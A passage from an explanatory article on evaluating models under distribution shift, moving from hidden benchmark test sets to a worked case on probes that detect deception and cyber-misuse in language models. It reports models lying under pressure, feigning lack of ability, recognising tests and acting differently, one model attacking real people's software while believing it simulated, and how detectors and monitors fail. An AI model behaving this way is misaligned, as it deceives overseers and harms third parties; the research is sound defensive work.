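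The method also needs a change before it can protect an out-of-distribution test. Under a distribution shift, a model might score 95% on the training set and 70% on the test even if it hasn't overfitted the training sample, so nearly every query would use up some of the budget. Dwork and colleagues note that the first estimate can come from any source, not just the training set. The developer could therefore split the out-of-distribution data at random, use one part openly for validation, and protect the other with the program. This would guard against overfitting to the patients in the protected part but not to the hospitals, because both parts come from the same hospitals.

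### Keeping the test secret

With a sealed test set, developers submit a model or its predictions and never see the test answers. Kaggle uses one part of its test data for a public leaderboard and another for the final ranking. *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends keeping several test sets for a series of competitions, so that each one can become validation data after its round. But organisers have to keep collecting new data, and outsiders can't inspect the hidden examples for mistakes.

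ARC-AGI shows how repeated use can make a hidden test set less reliable. ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks. In the first two, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that connects them, and applies it to a new grid. The organisers of four competitions between 2020 and 2024 scored entries on the same 100 hidden puzzles, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) estimates that they gave out about 10,000 scores. Each score revealed very little, but teams could learn which changes to their programs worked on those puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) therefore recommends one hidden set for the leaderboard and another for final scores.

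In the second version, the set for intermediate scores has 120 puzzles and is only "semi-private", because organisers have to send its puzzles to AI companies' servers to test their models. The security measures can also affect the result. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that solved 76.1% of the public puzzles and 72.9% of the semi-private ones. For the semi-private test, the organisers used a mode in which the company kept no data, but this also disabled the model's tools, and unstable servers caused further failures. The gap is therefore weak evidence of overfitting, especially since a score from 120 puzzles has a standard error of about 4 points.

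Keeping the evaluation set secret helps less if developers can make their own examples that closely resemble the hidden ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how developers could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions, and train on the correct ones. A model could then do well on the hidden puzzles without being good at unfamiliar problems.

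Some evidence suggests that leading models have had a lot of exposure to puzzles like those in ARC-AGI. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or its colours, but in its reasoning the model matched numbers to the colours ARC-AGI uses, such as green for 3. This strongly suggests that its training data included ARC-AGI material, though it doesn't suggest that the model had seen the hidden puzzles. Chollet and colleagues believe such exposure helps models, but they can't say how much it helps or whether developers intended the exposure.

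The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that hidden tests should be out-of-distribution from any public examples. The third version of its benchmark, released in 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules and goals the model has to discover. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect results on the 25 public games but treats them as evidence about those games only. Two of the models it tested came out after the games became public, so their developers may have trained them on related material. A high score on the hidden games would be much better evidence of a general skill.

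### Testing several kinds of shift

A developer can make a test harder to exploit by including several shifts and requiring the same trained model to handle all of them. In the earlier example of random guessing, a method that inverted the answer frequencies scored 68% on the inverted test and 32% on data with the original frequencies. No fixed way of guessing from frequencies can do well on both, but a model that uses the image can. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024) uses a dataset with a similar design, GQA-OOD, which keeps the original training set and separates test questions with common answers from those with rare ones, so researchers can score one model on both.

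Teney and colleagues also recommend testing on shifts of different strengths and kinds, such as new combinations of objects as well as new answer frequencies. Success on one kind of shift may not carry over to another. The methods tested in the 2021 study of bias reduction did not work well against several biases at once.

Testing on each extra shift requires more data, and developers could still report only the tests on which their model does well. They should choose the tests and the main score before seeing any results, and report every test separately. An average can hide the trade-off because, in the example, both ways of guessing average 50% over the original and inverted frequencies.

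A test that is hard to distinguish from normal use also helps. Gal advises evaluators to assume that someone will try to game the test, and gives the example of Volkswagen cars that reduced their emissions only when they detected laboratory conditions. On the road, they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Road measurements exposed this, whereas more laboratory tests of the same kind would not have. Evaluators of language models face a similar problem, because some models can detect when they are being tested.

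## Worked case: detectors of deception and misuse in language models

Companies that run language models want to know when a user asks for help with something harmful, such as a cyberattack, and when a model deceives its user. Both are rare in real conversations, so developers train most detectors on staged examples. They write attack requests themselves, or pressure a model until it lies. They know from the start that this training data is unrepresentative, and they have few real cases to test on.

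### Probes and what staged examples teach them

As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as its input. If x_j is the list for token j and the text has n tokens, the simplest probe gives the text the score

$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot x_j + b\right)$$

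where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The developer fits w and b to labelled examples and flags any text that scores above a threshold. Probes cost very little to run because the language model computes the activations anyway. Fomin's classifiers of malicious prompts were probes too, and they could often label a prompt by recognising which dataset it came from.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, tested a design meant to prevent such shortcuts. They gave a small model, Gemma 2 9B, the same factual statements twice, once with an instruction to pretend to be honest and once to pretend to be deceptive. The probe had to identify which instruction the model had received. Because the statements were the same in both cases, the probe couldn't use their topic to do this.

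The probe worked poorly on other data, with an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets of staged deception. On one of them, where the model has an incentive to lie about facts it can otherwise state correctly, AUROC was 0.374, so the probe usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. It also flagged harmless fiction. When Natarajan and colleagues instead trained and tested probes on random parts of the same dataset, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so a developer with only one of those nine datasets would have thought the detector was nearly perfect.

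Instructions that targeted particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, raised the average to 0.797. Some of that gain is luck, because the researchers tried all of these probes on each dataset and reported the best. With about 200 examples, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so the best of 16 equally good probes could score about 0.07 too high by chance. An error of that size can't explain the largest gain, from 0.374 to 0.697, but it could account for much of the smaller ones.

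*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports that the activation patterns a probe relies on most seem to encode surface features of its training dataset. Restricting the probe to patterns that a language model judged relevant to deception in general closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and an oracle on one new dataset, but only 25% on another.

### Training on half the lie types

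Such failures may occur because the training data contains scripted statements instead of lies the model came up with itself. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, from the training programme MATS and the AI company Anthropic, tested this explanation in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026). They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings designed to make models lie. For factual lies, they first asked a question neutrally to find out what the model believed, then asked again under pressure and looked for a contradiction. In other settings, models pretended to lack an ability, agreed with a user's mistake, or gave a false account of how they had reached an answer.

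Instead of training probes, Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 language models to read a conversation and answer the question "Did you lie?" They trained each detector on about 5,000 examples covering half of the lie types, with equal numbers of lies and truths, and tested it on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types used in training but was only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

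Suppose the scores for lies and truths follow bell curves with the same spread, and the developer accepts false alarms on 5% of honest answers. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch about 75% of lies, and one with an AUROC of 0.725 would catch about 21%.

The published examples suggest that the detectors learned cues that accompany lies. In a chess puzzle, the prompt for the honest answer tells the model that it is a strong player, while the prompt for the lie threatens to delete the model if it plays too well. In another setting, a star marks the wrong answer that the model then chooses and justifies. A detector can learn to recognize threats and stars without learning anything about lying. The results fit this explanation. Training on one kind of denied ability helped with another, but training on factual lies didn't help with lies told in a role. Combining more datasets didn't help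 either.

Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that a model may not have access to the reason for its answer. If it follows the star and then makes up a reason, the question "Did you lie?" is about something it can't observe. In support of this, untrained models did better when the researchers asked whether another AI had lied. The large model Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple questions and no fine-tuning, so most of the lies were detectable from the text.

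### Uncertain reference answers

The labels were also in doubt. Hopkins and colleagues first assigned them using simple signals, such as whether a model changed its answer after the user expressed an opinion. But models sometimes change their answers at random. When GPT-5 reviewed the cases with all the background information, it changed about 25% of the labels. The researchers used the revised labels for their main results, but still found them hard to trust. GPT-5 agreed with a human on between 60% and 100% of cases, depending on the type of lie, and the human checked at most ten cases of each type.

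Random label errors lower a measured AUROC too. If lies and truths are equally common and a share ν of the labels is wrong at random, a detector with a true AUROC of A has a measured AUROC of

$$0.5 + (1-2\nu)(A-0.5)$$

If a tenth of the labels were wrong at random, a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear as 0.74. But random errors can't explain why the detectors did so much worse on new types. If the labels for familiar types had the same share of errors, even a perfect detector would score only 0.90 on them, and these detectors scored 0.95.

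Label bias could explain part of the difference. If every change of answer in one setting is labeled a lie, a detector that learns this rule will score well there and badly elsewhere. Role-play is harder to label, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a model playing a company's spokesperson is lying when it repeats the company's false story.

### Different data for training, validation and testing

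Google DeepMind's detector of cyberattack requests shows how a developer can plan for such shifts. In January 2026, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, described probes that read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave each stage of the project different kinds of prompt:

| Kind of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
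| Ordinary short requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short, harmless security questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless security conversations with several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ordinary coding requests with very long attachments | No | No | Yes |
| Short attack requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attack conversations with several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attack requests with very long attachments | No | No | Yes |
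| Attack requests altered by known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Attack requests rewritten by a language model | No | No | Yes |

No prompt appears in more than one column, and even the kinds of prompt that appear in all three differ from column to column. The ordinary training requests come from one Google product, and those for validation and testing come from another. Validation uses only non-coding requests, and the test uses only coding requests, which are easier to confuse with cyberattacks.

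Kramár and colleagues left long prompts out of training because many had more than 900,000 tokens, and training on them cost 22 times as much. They made the validation data differ from the test data so that they wouldn't tune the threshold to the test distribution. They chose the threshold to minimise a weighted error, in which a false alarm on an ordinary request counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because nearly all real requests are harmless.

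These are the results for five probes:

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average over tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

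The probes look similar on short attacks. On long prompts, the first two miss most attacks and the third flags most ordinary requests. The fourth, which the team selected for further experiments, handles long prompts almost as well as the fifth and doesn't need the fifth's resource-intensive training.

Validation contained no long prompts, so the developers couldn't use it to detect any of these failures. They trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the best validation score, but another version often did much better on the test. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data could help. Adding a small set of long prompts, built from different code than the test prompts, would be sensible and consistent with the rules for selecting models under a shift. The team also chose the fourth probe after comparing test results, so its scores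 may be slightly too high, though the differences on long prompts are far too large for that to matter.

### Simulated tools and real conversations

Staged data can also transfer well. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe for a language model agent that runs commands and reads files. Setting up a real computer system for every training example is slow, so in many examples another language model made up the output of each command. In the others, the commands ran on an isolated real system.

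They compared probes trained on each kind of data, using the same test conversations with real commands. Their measure covers only thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless passages, and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. The probe trained on simulated commands scored 0.012 lower than the one trained on real commands, with a 95% interval from −0.025 to 0.001, so using simulated commands reduced performance little, if at all. Two similar comparisons, which varied the style of the requests and the model that produced the conversations, also gave small differences, the largest being a loss of 0.029.

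But all of these conversations came from one staged campaign, with the same methods for inventing attack goals and playing the user. When Alfano and colleagues tested on data from elsewhere, the staging mattered much more:

| Training data | New conversations from the campaign | Real use and outside suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign only | 0.937 | 0.698 |
| Campaign, real use and outside suppliers | 0.930 | 0.836 |

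Both training sets had just over 300,000 labelled passages, so the improvement from 0.698 to 0.836 came from the change of sources rather than more data. The change lowered the score on the campaign's own conversations by only 0.007.

The contrast with the lie detectors probably comes mostly from what changed between training and testing. Simulated commands changed only the replies the agent received and left the meaning of an attack the same, whereas a new lie type changed the behaviour the detector had to recognise. The amount of data may also have contributed, since the tool-use study had at least 149,000 training passages per probe and each lie detector had 5,000 examples.

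A fixed threshold also gave different false-alarm rates on different data. Alfano and colleagues chose a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. It flagged 2.5% of harmless conversations from the campaign, 6.9% of those from real use, and 0.56% in a separate collection of 3,217 real coding sessions. A developer who reported one of these figures as the detector's false-alarm rate would mislead anyone with a different mix of users.

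The reference labels are uncertain here too. A language model labelled both the training and the test data, so a probe that learned the model's mistakes would be marked correct for repeating them. When the researchers looked at passages labelled harmless that the probe had flagged within harmful conversations, many appeared harmful.

### When the model recognises a test

A constructed test can miss a fault in the training data, and it can also differ from real use in new ways. A staged scenario may have a tidy plot, a convenient temptation and invented names that real conversations lack. Language models increasingly detect such signs, an ability known as evaluation awareness. OpenAI notes that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

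In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, which draws on AISI's pre-release tests of new models. In 96% of episodes in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour. Anthropic's own audit used tools that read the model's internal activity to look for links between awareness of a test and specific choices the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the readings showed such a link in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for barely estimating how much awareness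 changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

That estimate matters more than the percentage of transcripts that show test awareness. Suppose a model misbehaves in 6% of situations it treats as real and 2% of those it treats as tests. If it treats 40% of test scenarios as tests, it will misbehave in 0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 2% = 4.4% of them, while the rate in real use could be 6%. If the model behaved the same way in both, awareness wouldn't bias the result.

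Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people unconnected to the evaluation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

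Evaluation awareness could mislead a detector as well. If the staged lies in its training data look more artificial than the honest answers, a probe might learn to detect whether the model recognizes a test instead of whether it is being deceptive. It would then do well on new staged lies and fail in real use. To check for this, the developer can test the probe on honest answers from scenarios that look as artificial as those that produced the lies.

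### Tests built from real usage

The most direct remedy is to build the test from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI did this for its GPT-5 series:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
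3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use a language model to grade the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and take the rates as forecasts.
5. After release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare.

The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 and also looked back at earlier releases. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. In 13 cases, a rate changed by at least half and the methods could be compared. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these, while OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts was right in 7. In the simulation, the model showed signs of evaluation awareness about as often as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

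For GPT-5.4, the simulation did only about as well overall as simply forecasting that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer to the actual rate in only 11 of 20 cases, though these included 8 of the 11 rates that changed substantially.

The largest forecasting error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model runs a web search just to do arithmetic. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own period of use. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the tools behaved. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Simulated tools were good enough to train the misuse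 probe, but forecasting how often a model misuses its tools requires more realistic ones.

A sample of real usage can also be unrepresentative. This one left out business customers, programmers using OpenAI's API, conversations with attached files, and people who hadn't agreed to share their data. The same graders produced both the forecasts and the "actual" rates, so comparing them can't reveal mistakes the graders made in both.

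Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the method with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use. The error was less than about 11-fold for 95% of the forecasts. The models' rankings on each kind of misbehaviour had an average rank correlation of 0.57 with their rankings in real use, which is useful for a first look but too weak to choose between similar models. Errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour related to agents and tools, which are largely missing from the old chats.

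Sheahan and Carroll also found some support for staged tests. They ranked 11 models by how often a language model found any fault in their replies to WildChat prompts. Their ranking correlated at 0.973 with one from Petri, a tool that stages conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this means that ordinary chats reveal serious risks or that both rankings mostly reflect common faults such as made-up facts.

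### Using real and staged data together

Real conversations are a poor source of rare events. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, a behaviour has a 95% chance of appearing at least once only if it occurs at a rate of about three per 100,000 or higher. A developer who wants to know how many attacks a detector misses therefore also needs staged attacks, preferably of types and from sources absent from the training data.

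But real traffic is ideal for measuring false alarms, because almost all of it is harmless, and false alarms largely determine whether a detector is usable. Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful, and the probe from the tool-use study performs as it did on its test conversations and the real coding sessions. In a million sessions, there would be 100 harmful ones:

| Threshold | Harmful sessions caught | False alarms |
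|---|---|---|
| Chosen to flag 5% of harmless validation conversations | 94 | 5,600 |
| Chosen to flag 1% of harmless validation conversations | 80 | 900 |

The developer can check the last column before release by running the detector on a random sample of real sessions and having people review the ones it flags. The middle column depends on how closely the staged attacks resemble real ones, so the developer should update it whenever reviewers confirm a real attack, including any that the detector missed.
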